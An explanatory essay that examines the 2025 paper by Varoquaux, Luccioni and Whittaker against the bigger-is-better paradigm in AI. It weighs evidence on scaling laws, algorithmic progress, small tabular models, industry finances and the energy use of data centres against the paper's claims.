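# The critique of the bigger-is-better paradigm in AI by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker

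## What does the paper claim, and what does it ask researchers to do?

The bigger-is-better paradigm is the assumption that larger models, datasets and computing budgets make artificial intelligence better and more valuable. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) attribute this assumption to researchers, investors, journalists and lawmakers. They argue that scale explains less of AI's progress than people suppose, that its costs cannot keep rising as they have, and that it leaves control of the technology with a few rich companies.

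Gaël Varoquaux, of the French research institute Inria, works on machine learning for tables of data and on scikit-learn, an open-source library known for small models that need little computing power. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face when she co-wrote the paper, has measured how much energy AI models use to answer a query. Meredith Whittaker, of the messaging organisation Signal, has written about academic researchers' dependence on large technology companies.

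Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) posted a first version under the same title on the preprint server arXiv in September 2024 and called it a "position paper". They revised it in March 2025 and published it that year at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In the published version, they dropped the label, added an objection to one of the best-known essays in the field and wrote a more forceful conclusion.

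The AI models the paper discusses are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or label an image. Both take compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer pays for a training run once but for inference at every query. Parameters also take up memory. At two bytes each, a common format, 11 million parameters fit in 22 megabytes, while 100 billion need 200 gigabytes. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

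### From AlexNet to a norm

Varoquaux and colleagues trace the paradigm to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. On the test images, its first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five guesses all missed the right answer 18.9% of the time. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), video-game chips that do many calculations in parallel. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", which Varoquaux and colleagues see as the recipe the field has followed since.

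But AlexNet's success depended on the arrangement of its parameters as well as their number. Removing any one of its convolutional layers made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the parameters.

Seven years later, the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin". He reasoned that a researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a system most quickly by building human knowledge into it. This works for a while, but computation gets cheaper, and before long a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the hand-crafted one, whose built-in knowledge has become an obstacle.

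One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in computer Go 20 years later, with the addition of programs that learned by playing themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also replaced hand-designed features with neural networks. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get, and he advises researchers to build systems that can make discoveries instead of filling them with discoveries people have already made. His advice is about choosing methods, and he does not claim that every task needs the largest available model or urge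 anyone to spend more.

In the published version, Varoquaux and colleagues added an objection to Sutton's explanation of the lesson, which he attributes to the "exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". They call this "partly incorrect", because the compute behind leading models has grown faster than its price has fallen, and bigger budgets have made up the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading training run uses 100 times as much compute as its predecessor from some years before, and that a unit of compute now costs a fifth as much. The new run costs 20 times as much as the old one. With the old budget, the lower price would have allowed only a fivefold increase in compute.

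Sutton's advice on methods still holds after this correction, because a method that turns extra computation into better results does so whether the computation got cheaper or somebody paid more for it. But the correction changes who can follow the advice. If falling prices alone drove progress, a university could expect to repeat today's leading experiment in a few years for a modest sum, but if progress also depends on rising budgets, waiting is not enough and the university falls further behind.

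Varoquaux and colleagues argue that research institutions then turned an observation about scale into a norm. A handful of benchmarks define the state of the art, and a record score helps researchers win awards, tenure and funding. Researchers have preferred to set records by scaling up, and reviewers have come to expect large experiments too. The paper quotes an anonymous reviewer of a 2024 submission on calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), who wondered if the problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. This is only one review, so it does not show how common such requests are. Requests like this push computing budgets beyond what most university laboratories can afford, which ties the laboratories more closely to industry.

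Outside research, the authors find the same assumption in law and in news reports that treat more compute as a sign of better results and commercial success. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both use large amounts of training compute as a marker of power and danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Two assumptions and three consequences

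Varoquaux and colleagues dispute the assumption that increases in scale drive improvements in performance. They cite benchmark scores that level off as models grow, and gains that came from better design or training at the same model size. They also dispute the assumption that all interesting AI problems require large models. They point to applications such as epilepsy surgery, where a study they cite found that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted patients' later seizures as well as deep learning did.

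They then describe three consequences of pursuing scale anyway. Its costs become unsustainable, because the compute that leading models need grows faster than hardware gets cheaper, and because efficiency gains tend to encourage more use. Data practices get worse, because developers gather datasets too large for anyone to document or audit, and the demand for data rewards surveillance. Power becomes concentrated in the companies that can afford the chips, and those companies then have a commercial reason to continue the race for scale. The abstract instead lists the neglect of useful applications, such as health, education and climate, as a separate consequence and leaves data out.

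The two halves of the argument depend on each other. If large models were the only route to useful AI, society might have reason to consider accepting the energy use and the concentration of power. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker deny the assumptions behind scaling, so they can present much of this harm as avoidable. A defender of scaling could therefore respond by showing either that the benefits do depend on scale or that the harms are smaller than the critics think.

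The central claim is stronger in some passages than in others. Near the start, Varoquaux and colleagues grant that scale is useful in some cases and complain of "too much focus on scale and not enough value on other research". In the abstract they go much further, promising to "refute" the assumptions that scale drives performance and that all interesting problems need large models. The second assumption is easy to refute, since one counterexample is enough, but few people would defend it in so sweeping a form, and they attribute it to a narrative, not to any named opponent. The first is much harder to refute. One of their own headings reads "Scale is one of many factors that matter", which could be true even if scale mattered more than all the other factors together. To refute the assumption, they would have to measure how much of the progress each factor accounts for.

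In the closing pages, Varoquaux and colleagues go further again, calling it "imperative" to stop treating scale as AI's "north star" and wanting the field to refocus on smaller models. In the milder arXiv version, they wanted researchers to stop treating scale as "a blanket solution for all problems". The difference affects what counts as evidence, because a call for the whole field to change direction is much harder to defend if large models keep improving, while a complaint about how researchers divide their attention can still be valid.

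### The proposed norms and the Pareto diagram

The remedies are modest beside that conclusion. Varoquaux and colleagues ask researchers to adopt three norms.

- **Value work on small systems.** Researchers should compare every large system with simpler baselines, diversify their benchmarks, and give credit for work on open questions such as causality and the measurement of uncertainty, even when the models involved are small.
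- **Report size and cost.** Every study should state the compute, energy and memory that its models need, for training and for inference. Free tools such as Code Carbon do much of the measuring.
- **Keep expectations reasonable.** Reviewers should not demand experiments more expensive than those a study already contains. A problem that occurs only in small models is still worth solving, because the solution lets people use cheaper models.

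The last norm would let some findings be published without testing whether they hold for larger models. That is a fair scientific question, and the reviewer of the calibration paper was asking it. Reviewers could reduce this problem by asking authors to claim no more than they tested, which requires no compute.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker plot task performance against computing resources to show what they want researchers to reward. The best models form a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model outperforms without using more resources. An invented example shows two ways to advance the frontier. Two older models, A and B, make up the frontier on some benchmark, and then two laboratories each release a new model.

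| Model | Score | Compute per query | Place on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 70% | 10 units | Stays on it |
| B (old) | 80% | 100 units | Drops off when D appears |
| C (new) | 85% | 1,000 units | Extends it to a higher score |
| D (new) | 80% | 20 units | Replaces B at a fifth of the compute |

C is what the authors call resource-intensive progress, and it makes the headlines. D is resource-efficient progress. On a leaderboard that lists only scores, D merely ties with a model that already existed. But for a hospital that can afford 50 units per query, C changes nothing, while D raises the best available score from 70% to 80%. (The authors' text has both kinds of progress moving to the right of the diagram. If compute increases to the right, efficient progress must move left.)

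Varoquaux (2026), in *2025 highlights*, called the resource-intensive approach "the easy route to task performance" and reported an attempt at a less resource-intensive one. TabICL, an open-source model for making predictions from tables, works in stages to reduce computation that grows with the square of the input size. According to Varoquaux, it runs faster than competing models, especially on ordinary processors, and performs best on larger tables.

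The diagram's usefulness depends on how its two axes are measured. The vertical axis is usually a benchmark score, and Varoquaux and colleagues themselves call benchmarks "unrepresentative proxies" for how models perform in use. The horizontal axis depends on which compute the researcher counts. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it to imitate a much larger "teacher" model. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, observe that distillation makes each query far cheaper but that gains in capability still depend on the large teachers. If researchers count only inference, a distilled model can look like a pure gain in efficiency, even though part of that gain comes from the teacher's resource-intensive training. Varoquaux and colleagues ask that studies report both training and inference, which would reveal some of this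 dependence, provided that the studies also reported the compute behind any teacher.

Program committees and journal editors can enforce the three norms only on work submitted to them, and some companies release their largest models without submitting a paper. Ravindran and colleagues note that companies mostly don't disclose the parameter counts of current frontier models, the most capable ones. The norms could change what universities study and reward, but they would not directly limit the spending and market power that the critics also object to.

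### Reception

Responses that engage with the paper have mostly been friendly. In October 2024 the trade site TechTalks ran a sympathetic summary, *The (not so) hidden costs of AI’s “Bigger is Better” paradigm*, which pointed out that even language models small enough for a phone take a great deal of compute and data to train. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, cites the paper's first version and attacks "blind belief in scaling" as a source of safety hazards. Dobbe was already an ally of Whittaker, having written with her on AI and climate change in 2019.

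The Indian Institute of Technology Madras makes the fullest use of the paper in a white paper of November 2026, which restates the three norms and reproduces the diagram. Ravindran and colleagues want India to define what a task requires and then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement. They cautiously conclude from the critique that scaling need not always be the default but should not always be discouraged either. Using the critique's vocabulary, they class OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as resource-intensive progress. The solution took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. An earlier intermediate result on the related Euler equations took about 100 agents some 50 hours, less than 1% of the agent-hours. Ravindran and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that breaking a problem into parts can work better than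 brute force. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups of agents solved different problems, and the diagram compares resource use only at equal performance.

No defender of scaling appears to have answered the paper point by point in published work, open peer reviews or AI researchers' forums. The opposing arguments are mostly for scaling in general, and some of the most influential, including Sutton's, are older than the paper.

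## Does better performance come from scale?

Varoquaux and colleagues' main evidence against scale is a figure with six graphs, one for each benchmark. Each graph plots the scores of competing models against their memory use or training time. Few benchmarks record model size, so the researchers had to estimate some of the sizes. For three benchmarks, they multiplied the number of parameters by two bytes.

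| Benchmark | Task | Measure of scale | Model size the authors mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE23 | Outline organs in abdominal CT scans | Average GPU memory in use | 1 GB |
| COCO | Find objects in photographs | Memory for the parameters | 0.7 GB |
| ADE20K | Label every part of a scene | Memory for the parameters | Up to 3 GB |
| Tabular data | Predict a value from the rest of a table row | Training time | None |
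| Massive Text Embedding Benchmark | Turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning | Model size in memory | 1.3 GB |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Answer questions posed in text | Memory for the parameters | More than 20 GB |

To study model size, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker fitted a cubic curve to the 0.75 quantile of the scores, which only a quarter of the models of a given size exceed. They wanted to follow the best model at each size but had too little data to estimate a higher quantile. They found that performance tends to level off after a certain size. They add that, on the language leaderboard, models of similar size differ in performance as much as models of different sizes do.

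### What a flattening curve can prove

The graphs are useful for choosing a model for one of these tasks. A hospital that wants to outline organs on scans, for example, has little reason to pay for a model many times larger than 1 GB. The graphs are much weaker evidence about what drives progress in AI, and several objections follow from how Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker built them.

One possible explanation for the flattening is that scores have a ceiling. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for this by analysing the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they estimate that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would rise to 69%, but one that scores 90% would rise only to 95%. The curve flattens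 even though each tenfold increase in compute has the same effect on the odds. The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the best scores on the two photograph benchmarks were well short of 100.

Those two graphs also mix models from different years. If a small model from 2022 has a better design than a large one from 2020, the two may get the same score, and a curve through both will be flat even if a larger version of each would have scored higher. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes on the same kind of data.

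Memory is also a poor stand-in for compute. Developers commonly estimate the compute for training a language model as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on 20 times the data, takes up a tenth of the memory but uses twice the compute. Developers have been making models smaller and training them for longer, a trend described in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter on the limits of AI.

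The language graph also leaves out the leading closed models of the time, because the leaderboard covers only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The size marked on the graph, 21.5 GB, corresponds to about 11 billion parameters at two bytes each, although the model described in the text has "hundreds of billions". A plateau among these models is weak evidence that the leading models had stopped improving.

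### Diminishing returns and what they are worth

Defenders of scaling accept that returns diminish. Their main evidence is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or parameters grow. For compute, the simplest version is

L = k × C^(−a)

where L is the error in predicting the next token, C is training compute, k is a constant and a sets how quickly the error falls. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that a was about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

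Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". On the usual graphs the error falls in a straight line, but both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along the line takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Varoquaux and colleagues make a similar point by citing Thompson and colleagues, who had extrapolated from earlier results to estimate that reaching a 5% error rate on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark would take another 567 times the compute.

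The dispute is therefore about what small gains are worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that they are worth a great deal. He was making a general case to the public, not answering the paper. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

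The conclusion depends heavily on the claim about value. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. Spending ten times as much is a bargain if each unit multiplies the system's economic value by 20, but costs soon exceed benefits if each unit multiplies it by three. Altman's word "super-exponential" implies that the multiplier keeps growing and would eventually pass ten. The essay contains no measurement of the multiplier, however, and his company depends on investors who believe the claim. Forethought acknowledges that he could be right, since a small improvement in accuracy might let a system do work it could not do before.

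Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, has made the best-known case for doubting that better performance comes from scale. Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She notes that Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters each, outperform the much larger Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the essay, she finds the same trend across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation and training on examples of following instructions.

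But the comparison with BLOOM confuses parameters with compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and BLOOM's developers used about 366 billion. By the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, Llama-3 8B took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations and BLOOM 4 × 10^23, so the model that performed better also used more compute. Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker, because its 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about five times the compute of Llama-3 8B.

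Hooker also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error on text, not its success at tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. These findings cast more doubt on Altman's promise of "continuous and predictable gains" than on whether scale improves performance, since performance can improve in unpredicted jumps.

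### Separating compute from better methods

To test whether scale drives progress, researchers have to estimate how much progress would have happened without it. They usually measure better methods by how much less compute they need to reach the same performance, so a technique that needs a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. Forethought, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the yearly growth of training compute at 4 times and the yearly gain from methods at 3 times. Multiplied together, these give a 12-fold gain a year, and methods contribute about 40% of it on a logarithmic scale. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other estimates of their share between 35% and 55%.

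Mertens and colleagues attribute far more of the performance at the frontier to compute. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer from a remainder specific to each model. Compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, but it accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best ones.

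These results are compatible because compute at the frontier grew so much. The top model used about 5,000 times as much compute at the end of the period as at the start, while methods shared across the field brought a 7.5-fold gain. The regression uses the base-10 logarithm of compute, and on that scale the two factors are 3.7 and 0.9. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50, and even within a single company, some models used compute about 40 times more efficiently than others.

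So the study supports Varoquaux and colleagues on most models, but it supports their opponents on the best ones. However, it relies mainly on one benchmark, and a regression cannot fully separate the effect of compute from the effects of factors that tend to accompany it. The developer effects account for a company's lasting advantages, but if the company bought better data at the same time as more chips, the regression may attribute some of the improvement to the chips.

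In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimented with removing algorithmic improvements from a small modern model, alone and in combination. They found that all the improvements they tested, taken together, made training less than ten times more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

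Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it in language models, can process a whole passage in parallel. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. With a very small budget of 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

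If this is right, progress cannot be divided neatly between compute and ideas. The Transformer would have been a fairly modest improvement without the extra compute, which would have improved performance much less with no Transformer to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this relationship, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

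It also poses a problem for the norm, proposed by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, that reviewers should not ask for larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea may look minor in a small experiment. A field that tested ideas only on small models could discard one as important as the Transformer.

The experiments were small, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Ho suspects is responsible for much of the improvement. His best guess is that methods and data together make training 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher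 estimate. These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence whether scale has contributed most of the progress.

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. *AI in 2025*, a review posted on LessWrong, judges that several of the largest training runs produced worse models than apparently smaller initial runs followed by better post-training. It attributes this to the cost of serving giant models and a lack of suitable hardware, not a failure of the scaling laws.

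Some scaling now happens at inference, where parameter counts don't capture it. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, at a much higher cost per query. On a graph of performance against parameters, such a model would appear to do well because of better methods rather than size, even though it may have used a great deal of compute to answer each question.

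### Tabular data and the need for large models

The paper makes a stronger case against the assumption that all interesting problems need large models. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a 2018 study that reported good predictions from hospital records using deep learning, but its appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. Medical datasets are often small, which makes it easier for a large model to memorise accidental patterns that do not hold for new patients.

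Their most developed example has held up less well over time. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared methods for making predictions from tables, such as a bank's customer records. Tree-based models, which combine many sequences of yes-or-no questions, predicted better than neural networks and trained much faster. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker use this result to argue that a method suited to the data can beat a fashionable one that needs more compute.

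Neural networks have since overtaken tree-based models. The change began with TabPFN, a Transformer trained on large numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes the rows with known answers as input and predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without further training. The first version handled about 1,000 rows. The second, released in January 2025, handled 10,000 and clearly outperformed tree-based models on tables of that size.

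*TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, including Varoquaux, 2025) extended the approach to 500,000 rows. For a table with n rows and m columns, the second TabPFN's computation grows as n²m + nm². TabICL first compresses each row into a fixed list of numbers, so its computation grows as n² + nm². With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, this comes to about 10 billion for TabPFN and 200 million for TabICL, a fiftyfold difference before other overheads. In tests on 200 datasets, TabICL matched the second TabPFN and ran up to 10 times faster. On the datasets with more than 10,000 rows, it beat both TabPFN and CatBoost, a leading tree-based method.

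TabICL's successor performs better and is still small. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report about 28 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet had in 2012. Training took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one high-end GPU, less compute than the original TabICL needed. Without tuning for individual datasets, the model outperformed a tuned version of the previous best model. Qu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied artificial data, architectural changes and a better training procedure. They also note that large language models adapted to tables still do worse than these specialised networks when there is enough training data.

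A general method trained on some 35 million artificial datasets has beaten trees, whose structure suited tables from the start. This is the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson", and it means the paper was wrong to treat the advantage of trees as settled. But the paper was right that a small model can solve a useful problem. The winning model fits in about 56 megabytes, and its designers improved it while reducing the cost of training. Varoquaux is not sure this will last and fears that research on tables is heading into "a race for scale again".

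### General intelligence and the record of 2026

Varoquaux and colleagues also dismiss general intelligence as an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable goal". They have reason to call it ill-defined, because there is no agreed test for it, but they give less support for calling it unattainable. Their evidence is that models exploit shortcuts in benchmarks, which shows that a high score can mislead but not that general intelligence is out of reach.

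Later results make the word look rash. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its new model. Shortcuts are a less plausible explanation for this score than for scores on multiple-choice tests, because the agent has to deliver finished work. In mathematics, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and then proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. An agent that fails on more than half of freelance projects can't replace human workers in general, but a system that can do some of those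 projects as well as research mathematics is far more general than the small, purpose-built models the paper recommends.

These gains alone do not show that scale caused them, because companies changed many things at once. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grew fourfold a year. Over the same period, developers improved their training data, their post-training and the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also let models use more compute on each task, and Anthropic's 41.3% came from a high-effort setting. To measure the effect of size, a company would have to train the same design at several sizes and give each version the same tools and the same amount of compute per task. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are an example of scale in inference,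 and the result does not show whether 10,000 copies of a smaller model would also have found the solution.

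## Are the costs and energy use of large-scale AI unsustainable?

Even where larger models perform better, their costs may rise too fast for the growth to last. Varoquaux and colleagues examine this using Epoch AI's database of notable models, which they define as highly cited ones. They find that between 2018 and 2024, the parameter count of the average notable model doubled every 7.1 months, a 3.2-fold increase per year. For the largest models (the 95th percentile), it doubled every 5.3 months, a 4.8-fold increase per year. Ten more years at that rate would make the largest models 6.5 million times bigger. The price of computer memory stayed nearly constant for a decade, so a model twice as large needed memory that cost about twice as much.

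In the main text, they call this growth "super-exponential", which would mean that the growth rate was rising. But in the appendix, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of model size, which describes exponential growth at a constant rate. The database is also missing some values, such as training costs and compute per query. The researchers filled these gaps with a statistical procedure that predicts each missing value from the others, including parameter count and publication date, so their graphs of rising costs partly repeat the trend in model size.

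Growth in size seems to have slowed since, at least among open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, which the authors describe as very large, came out in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that Luccioni co-founded, published tests of more than 20 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is a 4.2-fold increase in 21 months. The paper's growth rate for large models would have produced a nearly 16-fold increase, to about 10 trillion. A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, though.

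Parameter count is also a weaker guide to running costs than it used to be, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion for each token. Spending on compute shows less sign of slowing, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year.

### The cost of the best model and the cost of a given ability

Varoquaux and colleagues plot how many operations a single query takes. That number has grown faster than the operations per second that $100 buys in graphics hardware, and they conclude that the price of a query has risen over two decades. But this is the price of querying whichever notable model is new at the time. The cost of getting the same result as before has fallen.

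The tenfold yearly fall in cost that Altman describes suggests that AI is getting cheaper to run. So does the 50-fold fall in training compute that Mertens and colleagues found, since a model that needs less training compute is usually smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

Suppose the best model costs one cent per query this year. Next year a better one costs two cents, and a small model that matches this year's best costs a tenth of a cent. A hospital that was satisfied with the old model can switch to the small one and pay 90% less per query, while a software company that must offer its customers the best model pays twice as much. The paper's claim about rising costs holds for the software company, but the hospital saves money by following the paper's advice to use a small model.

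### The industry's finances

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker doubt that AI companies can afford to run their models for everyone. They cite estimates that ChatGPT cost OpenAI $700,000 a day to run in 2023 and that the company lost $5 billion in 2024. They also cite a report that gross margins in generative AI are often only 50–60%, mainly because of the cost of inference.

These figures don't all support the same conclusion. A gross margin of 50% is low for a software business, but customers still pay twice the direct cost of serving them. A company with that margin loses money because of its other spending, such as research and training the next model. Its losses may therefore come more from competing to build better models than from charging too little for queries.

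OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since the paper appeared. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Computing capacity also roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, so the company earned little more per gigawatt than before.

The sums involved are now much larger than those in the paper. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was likely to rise by another 75% in 2026. That would be about $700 billion. If the equipment and buildings lasted five years on average, the companies would need to earn back about $140 billion a year for the 2026 spending alone, before paying for electricity or staff.

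Much of this money is borrowed. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system and that share prices depended on AI producing the expected profits. If those profits don't arrive, investment could fall sharply. That would support the paper's warning about the growth in spending, but it would not make existing models more expensive to run.

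Varoquaux and colleagues use self-driving cars as a cautionary example. By 2024 fewer companies were trying to commercialise them, and according to the paper only Waymo remained after General Motors' Cruise suspended its service. In April 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, about five times as many as a year earlier. This growth does not show that Waymo is profitable, but it makes the example look premature. It was also an odd choice for a critique of scale, because the costs Varoquaux and colleagues mention are for sensors and human support workers, not large models.

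### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Making AI queries more efficient does not guarantee lower total energy use, because people may respond by running more of them. This is called the rebound effect. If the energy per query halves and people run twice as many queries, total consumption stays the same. If they run three times as many, it rises by 50%. When greater efficiency increases total consumption in this way, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

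The paper gives the example of AlexNet, whose designers showed that a few GPUs could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This might have made AI research cheap, but later developers used more and more GPUs, and training the latest language models takes millions of GPU-hours. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather makes a similar argument in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Nvidia's latest chips, at their lowest precision, use about a quarter as much energy per operation as its 2022 chips, but he sees no sign that such gains reduce AI's total energy use.

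But a rising total doesn't establish the paradox, because people also use more AI when it can do more. They might have done so even with less efficient chips, using even more energy. Neither the paper nor Hausfather estimates how much of the growth in use came from lower costs, which researchers would need to know to separate the two causes.

Efficiency has kept pace with computing before. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the computing work done in data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use grew by only 6%. Their electricity use has since begun to grow much faster, so the earlier record offers limited reassurance, but it does show that energy use doesn't automatically rise in proportion to computing.

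### The forecast of 1,000 terawatt-hours

Varoquaux and colleagues write that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the electricity consumption of data centres and AI to double in two years and to surpass Japan's, about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours), in 2026. That forecast can now be checked.

The IEA's original forecast, which Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) quotes, was more cautious. It started from 460 TWh in 2022, so any doubling would have taken four years. For 2026, the IEA gave a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case of just over 800 TWh. These figures included cryptocurrencies, which used about 110 TWh in 2022 and accounted for about 160 TWh of the 2026 base case. Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* described 1,000 TWh as a worst-case scenario.

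Without cryptocurrencies, the base case is about 640 TWh. The IEA estimates that data centres actually used 415 TWh in 2024, and its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17% the following year, which gives about 485 TWh. The research firm Gartner projects 565 TWh for 2026, as cited in *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use. If Gartner is right, the IEA's base case was about 13% too high, and the number the paper chose was 77% too high.

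Consumption may still reach that level around 2030. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh by then in its base case, just under 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the agency raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). So the paper was about four years early but right about the direction, since data centres' electricity demand grew 17% in 2025 while global demand grew 3%. Not all of this consumption is for AI. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total, or about 175 TWh, to servers optimised for AI.

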